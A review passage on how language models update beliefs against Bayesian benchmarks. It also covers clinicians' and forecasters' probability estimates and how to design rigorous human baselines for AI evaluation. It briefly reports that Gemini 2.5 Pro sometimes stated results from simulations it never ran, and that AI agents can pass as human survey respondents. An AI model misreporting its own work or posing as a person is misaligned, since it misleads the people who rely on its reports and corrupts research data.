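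The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the change in log-odds that Bayes' rule requires and the change a model actually makes, across 6,460 comparisons. It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and generally rose with size. But a model that always made a third of the required change would have a perfect correlation, so the researchers also report the slope of actual change against required change. The slope was below 1 for every model, so by this measure they all revised too little. For the ten models listed in detail, it was between 0.30 and 0.48.

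Random error probably makes the shortfall look larger than it is. The probability a model gives a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, which adds noise to the required updates and flattens the slope. If this noise caused all the scatter, the corrected slope would be the reported slope divided by the squared correlation. For the largest model in each of the five families, the corrected slopes would be 0.74 to 0.93, so these models would still revise too little, but by much less.

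### Longer interactions

Updating can also get worse as evidence accumulates. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly faces an opponent of one of two types. If one type plays action A 70% of the time and the other plays it 30% of the time, each A should multiply the odds of the first type by 7/3, no matter how late in the game it comes.

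The researchers measured the models' beliefs with probes and by asking the models. They calculated the coherence coefficient for each round, using the opponents' true strategies as the benchmark. For the probed beliefs, the coefficient fell below half its starting value by round 10. In a poker game and a social deduction game, it did so by the third turn. Llama's slope began at about 1 and then fell, so its early updates were about the right size and its later ones were too small.

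A model that tracked the proportion of A's would show this pattern. If half the rounds so far were A's, another A raises the proportion by 17 percentage points after two rounds but by only 2 after 20. People make a similar mistake in urn experiments.

The models also chose poorly. In about 95% of the simple games, the best action given the probed belief would have earned more than the model's own play. The models may not have held the probed beliefs, because a simple predictor using the game's history estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. But they also earned less than they could have by acting on their stated beliefs, and they favoured whichever action was labelled "A". In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

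### Overreaction to experimental results

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model searched for the best combination of ingredients, such as a solvent and a base for a chemical reaction. It proposed ten batches of experiments and saw the results after each batch.

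The researchers had another language model read the written reasoning and estimate how likely the tested model thought each ingredient was to be in the best combination, rather than asking the tested model for probabilities. A separate estimate came from the experiments the tested model proposed, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

One measure of overreaction compared movement in beliefs with the fall in uncertainty, as in the tests on betting markets. The other, the Martingale score, is the slope from a regression of belief changes on earlier beliefs. A Bayesian can't predict the direction of their own next revision, so the slope should be zero. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, which is a sign of overreaction. Both measures showed overreaction, even when meaningless categories replaced the chemistry. Beliefs moved about three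 times as much after the first results as they did later.

Measurement error can produce the same pattern. If a model's belief stays at 50% but the judge estimates it at 60% and then 50%, the belief seems to have fallen from a higher level. Akke and colleagues corrected for this error and still found overreaction.

*Martingale Score* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that models tended to become entrenched in their initial views as they reasoned. Measurement error can't explain that result, because it pushes the score towards overreaction. The tasks more likely explain the difference, because the models in that paper were mostly developing their own arguments, while those working on the biochemical task received new data after every batch.

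Another weakness of the biochemical result is that both estimates may partly reflect what the model planned to test next. The models tended to propose experiments close to earlier ones, although 92% of their reasoning records mentioned exploring. A model that keeps testing variations on its best result could look more certain of that result than it is.

### Newer models

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both current in mid-2026. The models read up to 16 real experimental results and stated the probability of a related hypothesis, for example that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. If the results lead a model to double its stated odds, the hypothesis should be true at twice the odds.

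The paper summarises this with a slope, β, which is the change in the actual log-odds per unit change in the stated log-odds. Here, a slope below 1 means overreaction. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen3 answering without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. The two newer models had higher slopes, but still below 1. A version of Qwen3 trained to give accurate probabilities reached 0.89, which was statistically compatible with 1.

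*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) covers GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all from the second half of 2026. For example, a model might be told that the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, and then that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby, which should make rain less likely. On average, all 15 model set-ups changed their probability estimates in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, the change was clearly smaller when the new information began with "Someone said that".

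When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, answers of 0% or 100% became less common in every set-up. The average movement shrank by as much as 14 points in one set-up but hardly changed in others.

### Why the results disagree

| | Newest models in the main tests | Source of beliefs | Size of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | 2024 | Token probabilities | Too small |
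| Samanta and colleagues, coin task | 2024 | Token probabilities | Often too small in small models, too large in large ones |
| Sobotka and colleagues | 2025 | Probes and stated beliefs | Increasingly too small |
| Akke and colleagues | Early 2026 | Written reasoning and actions | Too large |
| Igoe and colleagues | Mid-2026 | Stated probabilities | Too large |
| Jhang | Second half of 2026 | Stated probabilities | Not judged |

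The tasks and measures changed along with the models, so the table does not establish that newer models overreact and older ones underreact. Even for the same model, the conclusion can depend on which slope is used. Suppose the correct changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, and a model makes 80% of each change on average, plus random error with the same standard deviation. The slope of its updates on the correct ones is 0.8, which indicates underreaction. The slope of the correct updates on the model's is 0.8/(0.64 + 1), or 0.49, which indicates overreaction by the measure that Igoe and colleagues use. The second slope is below 1 because the model's individual updates are noisy, even though its average response is too weak.

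Comparisons within a single study are more informative. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, switching on reasoning improved performance, which shows that the computation a model does before answering matters. Reasoning wasn't enough when the likelihoods had no exact formula. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run, but came close to the correct answer once it could run code.

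The direction of the evidence also affects how much models update. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that advice against a model's answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required, while supporting advice changed it 1.1 times as much as required. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), stronger evidence led to larger revisions, but equally strong signs of improvement and deterioration had unequal effects.

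Models, tasks and measurement therefore all contribute to the results, and no study separates them well enough to show which matters most. A useful next test would be to give current models the same coin and game problems and measure their beliefs in several ways.

### What a human comparison would add

Tests without human participants can't show whether an error is peculiar to language models. The models given the biochemical task overreacted to early data, and basketball fans gave too much weight to early shots too. Nobody has given people the biochemical task, so we don't know whether they would overreact less than the models did.

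The button game shows how much a human score can add to a comparison with the Bayesian benchmark. With their basic reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120b lost 8.8 percentage points of accuracy through poor inference and Grok 3 mini lost 1.7, so both fell short of the benchmark. Guiomar and colleagues found that people lost 5.8 points, which means gpt-oss-120b was worse than people at inference and Grok 3 mini was better.

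These tests also can't show whether an item is hard for people. In the biology test, Claude Opus 5 would rate a true hypothesis as more probable than a false one about 75% of the time, compared with 82% for the best specially trained model. The evidence therefore supports better judgements than Opus made, but the test doesn't show how well biologists would do with the same 16 results. In Jhang's test, human annotators had marked only whether each new fact made the hypothesis more or less likely, so Jhang draws no conclusion about whether a movement of 16 or 29 points is too large or too small.

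## Doctors and forecasters as the comparison

Doctors revise the likelihood of a disease when a test result arrives, and professional forecasters revise the probability of an event as news comes in. Students and people recruited online rarely have to put numbers on their beliefs, so the scores of doctors and forecasters should be a higher baseline for an assistant.

### Before and after a test result

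*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 practitioners in US primary care. About half were residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the rest were attending (fully qualified) physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The practitioners read short cases and, without looking anything up, estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The researchers took the correct ranges from the medical literature.

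In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same cases, 100 times each. In one case, a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors has a mammogram.

| Chance of breast cancer | Correct range | Practitioners (median) | GPT-4 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% |
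| After a positive result | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| After a negative result | under 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% |

The practitioners' largest mistake was starting with too high a probability. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, which is within the range of likelihood ratios the literature supports, 13 to 33. Morgan and colleagues also calculated the ratio each person had implicitly used, and the median was 44, so the typical individual did overinfer. But someone who started at 0.25% and used a ratio of 44 would have ended at 10%, just above the correct range. Urn experiments can't reveal errors in people's priors, because the experimenter supplies the prior.

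How well practitioners updated depended on the test. After a negative mammogram, the typical practitioner didn't revise at all, though the odds of breast cancer should have fallen to a quarter of their earlier value or less. After a positive exercise stress test for heart disease, the median response multiplied the odds by 21, when the correct factor was between 2 and 2.7. For a positive urine culture, the median factor was 9, which was correct. Morgan and colleagues point out that real results come in degrees, so a doctor who imagined a strongly abnormal stress test would have had some reason to revise by more.

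GPT-4's 8% is within the correct range, but partly because two errors cancelled. Its starting estimate was too high, and moving from 1% to 8% implies a ratio of only 8.6. (The published table gives a median of 1% but puts both quartiles at 2%, so one of these figures must be a misprint. Starting from 2% would make the revision even smaller.)

The survey also included a problem with stated probabilities. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test would give one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. The practitioners' median answer was 95%, which would be correct if half of all people had the disease. GPT-4 answered 2%. Medical experience evidently gives little protection against base-rate neglect. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities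 regardless of the test results*, a later survey of 414 doctors in Istanbul, found that their estimates were too high in all six scenarios.

In every case, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the practitioners' before testing and after negative results. After positive results, it was smaller in two cases, about the same in two and larger in one. However, average error favours a single model over a varied group of people. For example, in a case where a man had bacteria in his urine but no infection, the correct probability before testing was at most 1%. The median estimate was 20% among practitioners and 26% across GPT-4 runs, but the practitioners' average error was larger (32 points against 26) because some of them gave very high answers.

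GPT-4's scores are out of date, but more recent comparisons still have measurement problems. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists as data on patients with a brain haemorrhage accumulated over three phases. The model was no worse than the specialists at telling which patients would develop a dangerous loss of blood supply. But the specialists chose among four risk categories, while the model gave finer probabilities, which can rank two patients whom a specialist would put in the same category. When the researchers reduced the model's answers to the same four categories, they could no longer show that it matched the specialists in the first phase.

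### Diagnosis when the doctor has to ask

Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested a longer process in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If the file doesn't contain a requested result, this model makes up a plausible one, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A second model grades the final diagnosis, and the benchmark also adds up the cost of visits and tests.

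| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, a cheaper setting | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO, the most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO, Microsoft's own system, has one model (here OpenAI's o3) play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding, while another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

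The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the table's figures for AI systems cover all 304. The systems tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap.

A more serious objection is that the doctors worked without their usual tools. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they had no search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists to consult. Clinicians on the surgical podcast Behind the Knife made the same point in *Journal Review in Artificial Intelligence* and added that many of the diseases were very uncommon.

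Nori and colleagues reply that the original cases are online, so doctors could have found the answers by searching. They add that some search engines now show AI-written summaries, so the doctors' scores would have partly reflected the models' ability. They accept that the human result is only a first approximation. Their concerns are a good reason to block web searches but a weaker one to withhold textbooks and colleagues, which would seldom have revealed the published answer. No group of doctors worked with these resources, so nobody knows how much they would have raised the doctors' score of 19.9%.

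All 21 doctors were also generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. The researchers asked the doctors to complete as many cases as they could. They averaged 36 cases at about 12 minutes each, or roughly seven hours of work. Every patient had a real disease, so the test can't measure how often doctors or models would diagnose illness in a healthy person.

The 19.9% score is hard to interpret as a measure of belief revision because the benchmark doesn't separate poor inference from gaps in knowledge and poor questions. For example, a doctor who has never heard of a disease in effect gives it a prior of zero, which no test result can raise.

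Later work has made these tests larger. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive benchmark of 4,421 cases and found that giving the model a list of candidate diagnoses helped it ask better questions, though mainly in combination with other changes. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) reports that models often do worse when they have to obtain the information themselves, much as they did in the four-button game. It also reports that a simulated panel of doctors outperformed generalists on emergency department admissions, so the advantage doesn't seem to be limited to journal cases.

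### Scoring forecasts when nobody knows the right probability

Researchers can compare forecasters by checking their predictions against outcomes over many questions, even though no one can calculate the correct probability of an event such as a government falling by June.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the best possible estimate from the available information is p. The forecaster's expected score is then

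p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = (f − p)² + p × (1 − p)

Lower scores are better. The last term is the same for everyone, so the expected difference between two forecasters' scores depends only on how far each forecast is from p, even though nobody knows p. The rule also rewards honest forecasting, because the expected score is lowest when f equals p.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, and Ann forecasts 70% while Bob forecasts 90%, Ann's expected Brier score is 0.21 and Bob's is 0.25, where lower is better. But if the event happens, Bob scores better on that question, with 0.01 against Ann's 0.09. It would take about 84 independent questions like this one for Ann's expected lead to reach two standard errors. Real outcomes can therefore replace a Bayesian benchmark for ranking people and models, but only with many questions, and they don't show how far the best forecaster is from the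 optimum.

### Small, frequent revisions

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used such scores to study how good forecasters update. Their data came from a 2011–2015 tournament in which 515 volunteers gave probabilities for 481 questions about world events and could revise them at any time. The researchers measured each person's habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so luck on particular questions couldn't create a link between the two.

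The average participant in the tournament made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at each revision. More accurate forecasters revised more often and in smaller steps. The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), on which always saying 50% scores 0.5. The predicted score was 0.33 for people who typically moved by 10 points and 0.39 for those who moved by 31. The gap between frequent and infrequent updaters was also 0.06. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, later averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time.

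Small revisions do not necessarily indicate underinference. People who made small revisions had more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who updated often started out no more accurate than others, but their final forecasts were much more accurate.

To check whether people were revising their forecasts too little, the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with larger and smaller revisions. Making each revision 20% to 30% larger improved the final scores by only 0.3%. As a group, these forecasters showed little of the underinference common in urn experiments, although some may have revised too much and others too little.

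Habits and accuracy could go together because able people have both. Training gives somewhat better evidence of cause, because the researchers assigned it at random. In Scientific American, they report that an hour of training led people to revise their forecasts more often and in smaller steps, and to forecast more accurately. The course also taught other skills, such as finding base rates, so smaller steps may not explain all of the improvement.

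### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) continually compares models with people on questions that are still open when the forecasts are made, so the answers can't have been memorised. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest from data series such as share prices. In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best models.

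The benchmark now reports a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √average Brier score) × 100

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50. When the index was introduced in March 2026, superforecasters scored 70.6 overall and the best models scored 67.9. The models ranked behind only the superforecasters and were already ahead of the general public, whose forecasts the benchmark also includes.

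By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 11 August, the leading system, from Cassi AI, scored 76.6 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters (Dominus 2026, in *The Copier Line*, which also explains how the benchmark produces these scores).

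The scoring rule adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on questions where the market averaged 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The benchmark then adds the market's average over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August, to get 0.0596 and an index of 75.6. In April, when the pool was easier, the same −0.0173 gave an index of 80.3. The human score fell by nearly five points without anyone making a new forecast, so only gaps between scores measured on the same date are very informative.

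Forecasters also saw a recent market price for each of these questions. Dominus calculates that submitting that price unchanged would have scored 70.9 in August. Superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher than that and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points higher, so someone could have earned most of either score without doing any forecasting.

The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, in which 39 superforecasters each answered once. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that superforecasters normally discuss questions and keep revising their forecasts, and that this round allowed little of either. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the tournament results support its point about revising. But the systems also submit only one forecast per market question. The human score is the group's median, which is usually more accurate than any one member, so it isn't easy to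 beat. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

A second contest collected new human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Both contests indicate that the best AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, among those that still need testing.

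### How far experts and tools move the baseline

Seniority made little difference in the mammogram case. After a positive result, the median estimate was 60% for residents, 50% for attending physicians and 60% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all far above the correct 3–9%. Individuals differed much more in the Microsoft test. The best doctor diagnosed 41% of cases correctly, about twice the average but still below GPT-4o. Doctors' scores also depend on the mix of cases. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested doctors from residents to senior specialists on 82 hormone-related cases. The doctors' accuracy fell as the diseases became rarer, while the accuracy of the paper's AI system stayed stable.

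Access to AI can close most of the gap between clinicians and the AI working alone. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted AI after forming their own view and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87%, so its lead fell from 12 points to 2 when clinicians consulted it first. But *Agentic AI in medicine* describes one trial in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning and another in which it improved their decisions about managing patients.

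In forecasting, the result now depends on how the organisers choose the teams. Four of the ten Metaculus professionals beat every individual bot, so one professional picked at random as the baseline would probably have lost to the best bot. The bots' result depends just as much on selection, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. The top teams were only 0.26 points apart, so a slightly different choice of people or bots could easily have reversed the result. But the doctors' estimates after a mammogram are so far from the correct range that a different mix of doctors would not change the conclusion.

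## How to build a human baseline for an AI assistant

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and concluded that most of the comparisons aren't very trustworthy. In their lay summary, they note, for example, that many studies test too few people and others in effect give people and models different tasks. Research on belief updating often has the second problem. People in the flight experiment had less evidence than the models, people in the button game used a different interface, and the doctors in Microsoft's test had to work without their usual tools.

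Wei and colleagues wrote recommendations and a checklist, drawing on measurement theory and on how psychologists, economists and political scientists compare groups of people. The checklist covers designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. They used it to review the 115 baselines, and other researchers can use it to plan new ones.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological abilities, developers state how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had, how they recruited them and what resources they allowed. They also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

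### Choosing the people

A designer should start with the claim the baseline has to support, because that claim determines whom to test. If a company says its assistant guesses travellers' preferences better than an ordinary person would, it should test ordinary people. If it says the assistant could do a travel agent's job, it should test working travel agents with their usual software. Experts are also the right group to test for finding out how far skill can narrow the gap between human performance and the Bayesian benchmark.

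*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. That sample suits a comparison with human ability in general, but it would not represent travel agents well.

A carefully run baseline can still be a poor measure of people in general if it tests only a few similar people. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested people on the tasks used for embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that programs can compare meanings. They matched the instructions closely and reported confidence intervals. People scored 77.6% on average, and the best model scored 80.1%. But only one or two people did each task, and all of them were men aged 20 to 35 who worked in language technology. For the classification tasks, the intervals reflect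 the number of test items, so they can't show how much other people's scores would differ.

El Assadi and colleagues sensibly treat the human scores as a diagnostic tool instead of a ceiling. When people labelled the emotion in short texts, they matched the official answer only 45.8% of the time and often disagreed with each other, which suggests that the official answers are doubtful. A model with a higher score may only have learned the habits of whoever labelled the data.

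The amount of practice people get before the test also has to fit the claim. In the flight experiment, the fine-tuned models had practised but the people had not. Adding a group of people who first practise on twenty travellers would show how much of the difference comes from training.

### Matching the task

Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to tools. For a test of belief updating, the instructions should include the prior. People and AI systems should also answer questions about the same travellers and held-out option sets, after the same number of completed rounds.

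Memory is harder to match. A model always has a written history, so giving people one makes the test a fairer comparison of reasoning. Withholding it shows how people would manage in an ordinary conversation. Researchers who are unsure which to choose could show the history to a randomly chosen half of the participants, which would also measure how much forgetting worsens performance.

Tools raise a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, because that is how people will use it. They admit this is a little like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. If the assistant can run code, it is probably fairest to test it with and without code, and people with and without a spreadsheet.

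The test items should be new, since a model may have seen published ones in training, and they should come in several versions. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a test of analogies such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" An earlier study had found that GPT-3 did better than people on most such tests. When Mitchell and Martha Lewis changed the order of the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

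Mitchell also recommends control experiments that test other explanations for a good score. For example, to check that an assistant isn't just assuming that everyone likes cheap flights, researchers could sometimes give it a different traveller's choices as evidence. If its accuracy hardly changes, it wasn't learning much from the choices. The same control would work for people.

### Measuring choices and beliefs

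Researchers should collect both choices and stated beliefs, so that they can tell faulty inference from poor decisions. Asking people about their beliefs may change their choices. To check for this, researchers could ask half of the participants for their beliefs in every round and the other half just once, at the end. If the two halves choose equally well, the repeated questions did not make choices worse.

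### Paying people and excluding them

Researchers should pay participants more for better answers, because a low score from someone with no reason to try is weak evidence of their ability. For choices, a bonus for each correct recommendation is enough. For probabilities, researchers can use a payment rule that rewards honest answers, such as the one Holt and Smith used in their cup experiment.

The size of the bonus matters too. *General Social Agents* (2025) compared AI models' predictions with how people played 1,490 different games. It paid a random 1% of participants a dollar for every point they earned, so each point was worth one cent on average. If everyone were paid 20 cents per correct answer on ten flight choices, someone who improved from 47% to 77% accuracy would earn an extra 60 cents. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI, recommends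 fitting the payment to the study's goals and documenting it.

Excluding participants can change the human score as much as a real difference in ability would. Suppose 20% of participants in the flight task click at random and are right a third of the time, while the others are right 50.4% of the time. The average is 47%. Excluding the random clickers raises it by 3.4 points, almost to the 51% that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored.

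Researchers who choose the exclusion rules after seeing the scores can influence whether people or the assistant come out ahead. *General Social Agents* preregistered its rules, publishing them before any human data was collected. The study recruited 4,500 people and kept 4,249 after removing those who failed an attention check, ran out of time or gave an invalid answer. A good report gives the score with and without the excluded people.

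Rules for excluding participants should depend on conduct, such as failing an attention check, and never on accuracy in the test itself. Models need matching rules. If a person who gives no usable answer is excluded but a model that does the same is marked wrong, the comparison favours people.

### How many choices a comparison needs

In the flight experiment, people scored 47% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51%. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size (80% power), and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when none exists. The number of independent choices they need from each side is

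n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.47 and p₂ = 0.51, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.499 / 0.0016, or about 2,450 choices on each side. Halving the difference to two percentage points would roughly quadruple that number.

Researchers can easily collect more answers from a model. If they collect enough to make its score almost exact, only the sampling error in the human score remains, and about 1,220 human choices are enough. In the last round of the flight experiment, 720 people each made one choice. With that many choices, the smallest gap researchers could reliably detect is about five points, even if they knew the model's score exactly.

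These figures assume independent choices. Several choices by one person usually aren't independent, because someone who has misunderstood the traveller will tend to be wrong repeatedly. If each person makes m choices and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the total number of choices has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Testing each person on several held-out sets still saves a lot of money, because people spend most of the session learning about the traveller. The table shows what researchers would need to match 2,450 independent choices, assuming a correlation of 0.1, an eight-minute main session, half a minute per held-out set and pay of $12 an hour.

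| Held-out sets per person | People needed | Cost of their time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,450 | $4,200 |
| 5 | 686 | $1,400 |
| 10 | 466 | $1,200 |
| 20 | 356 | $1,300 |
| 50 | 290 | $1,900 |

About ten sets per person is cheapest under these assumptions. Beyond that, extra answers mostly repeat what earlier ones showed, and the study would need at least 245 people however many sets each person completed. The right correlation is uncertain, so researchers should estimate it in a pilot study. The spread of scores in the button game implies a correlation of only about 0.03, but it could easily be higher for flight assistants, because they would apply the same belief about one traveller to every held-out set.

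Choices can also cluster by simulated user, as they probably did in the flight experiment. With 15 people per traveller and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the 720 choices gave only as much information as 300 independent ones. Recruiting more people for the same 48 travellers could never have raised that above 480. Giving each participant a different traveller avoids this problem, and there are 624 to choose from. Testing the model on the same travellers and flights also helps, because an unusually hard set then lowers both the human and model scores.

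The simple formula can make an estimate look much more precise than it is. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examined 712,930 submissions by 408 online participants and found signs of help from ChatGPT in 1.00% of the submissions. Treating the submissions as independent would give a 95% range of 0.98% to 1.02%. Sehgal and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random samples of participants, keeping all of each person's submissions, and recalculated the rate each time. This method, called a cluster bootstrap, gave a range of 0.72% to 1.32%, about 13 times as wide. The same method works for a human baseline.

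### Showing the range of individuals

An evaluation should present the human score alongside the chance score, the Bayesian benchmark and the spread of individual scores. Burnell and colleagues suggest reporting the percentage of people that an AI system outperforms.

With few choices per person, most of the spread in scores is luck. If everyone had the same 47% chance of being right, about 15% would still score 80% or more after five choices each, and a reader might take them for experts. With a hundred choices each, the standard deviation from luck alone shrinks from 22 percentage points to 5. Researchers who can't collect that many should use a statistical model to separate luck from ability before they report percentiles.

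One choice per person, as in the last round of the flight experiment, can't show how individuals differ. This is another reason to use several held-out sets, even when the average is precise enough.

### When participants use AI themselves

A human baseline loses its purpose if the participants ask a chatbot for the answers. Sehgal and colleagues measured most directly how often this happens on Prolific, where Qiu and colleagues recruited participants for the flight experiment. Sehgal's team studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories. The team matched the chats to the studies by time, and a language model judged whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

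About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but they used it for only 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years. The busiest 5% of AI users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% figure could be too low, because three-quarters of the participants also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user.

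The rate in a particular study can be much higher. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in mid-2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI, who copied questions and pasted in outside text, or who pasted text repeatedly. These made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Open-ended questions seem to attract the most AI use. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at almost a third in text-heavy crowd work. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports copying and pasting, a sign of AI use, in up to 45% of submissions to one study, although Xu and Malkin note that this measure gives only an upper limit.

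AI agents that complete a whole study without a person are a separate problem. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and found automated responses in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for this study and built its detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has shown that AI agents can pass as survey respondents, objects that outsiders can't check the detector. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, which used other tests, between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed, so false alarms can't explain most of the higher rates, though people at home may be less attentive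 and so fail more often.

The effect of AI use on a human baseline depends on how many participants use it. Suppose unaided people are right 47% of the time and those who use AI are right 75% of the time. If 1% use AI, the average rises by 0.3 points, which hardly matters. If 8% do, it rises by 2.2 points, more than half of the gap between people and Gemini 1.5 Pro. AI use could also lower the average. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of the suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because they clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

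Belief-updating tests are hard to protect from AI use because they mostly collect choices and numbers, while Prolific's optional detector for AI help screens only free text. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved such fixed-format answers. Participants also had little reason to fear losing their pay, since they received it for all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies known to prohibit AI. Better-paid studies had more AI use, so a bonus for accuracy may encourage some of it.

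Xu and Malkin tested several remedies for AI use by participants. When they asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four out of 50 to none, a difference that could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly, since at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. Recording copying and pasting without blocking it was more informative.

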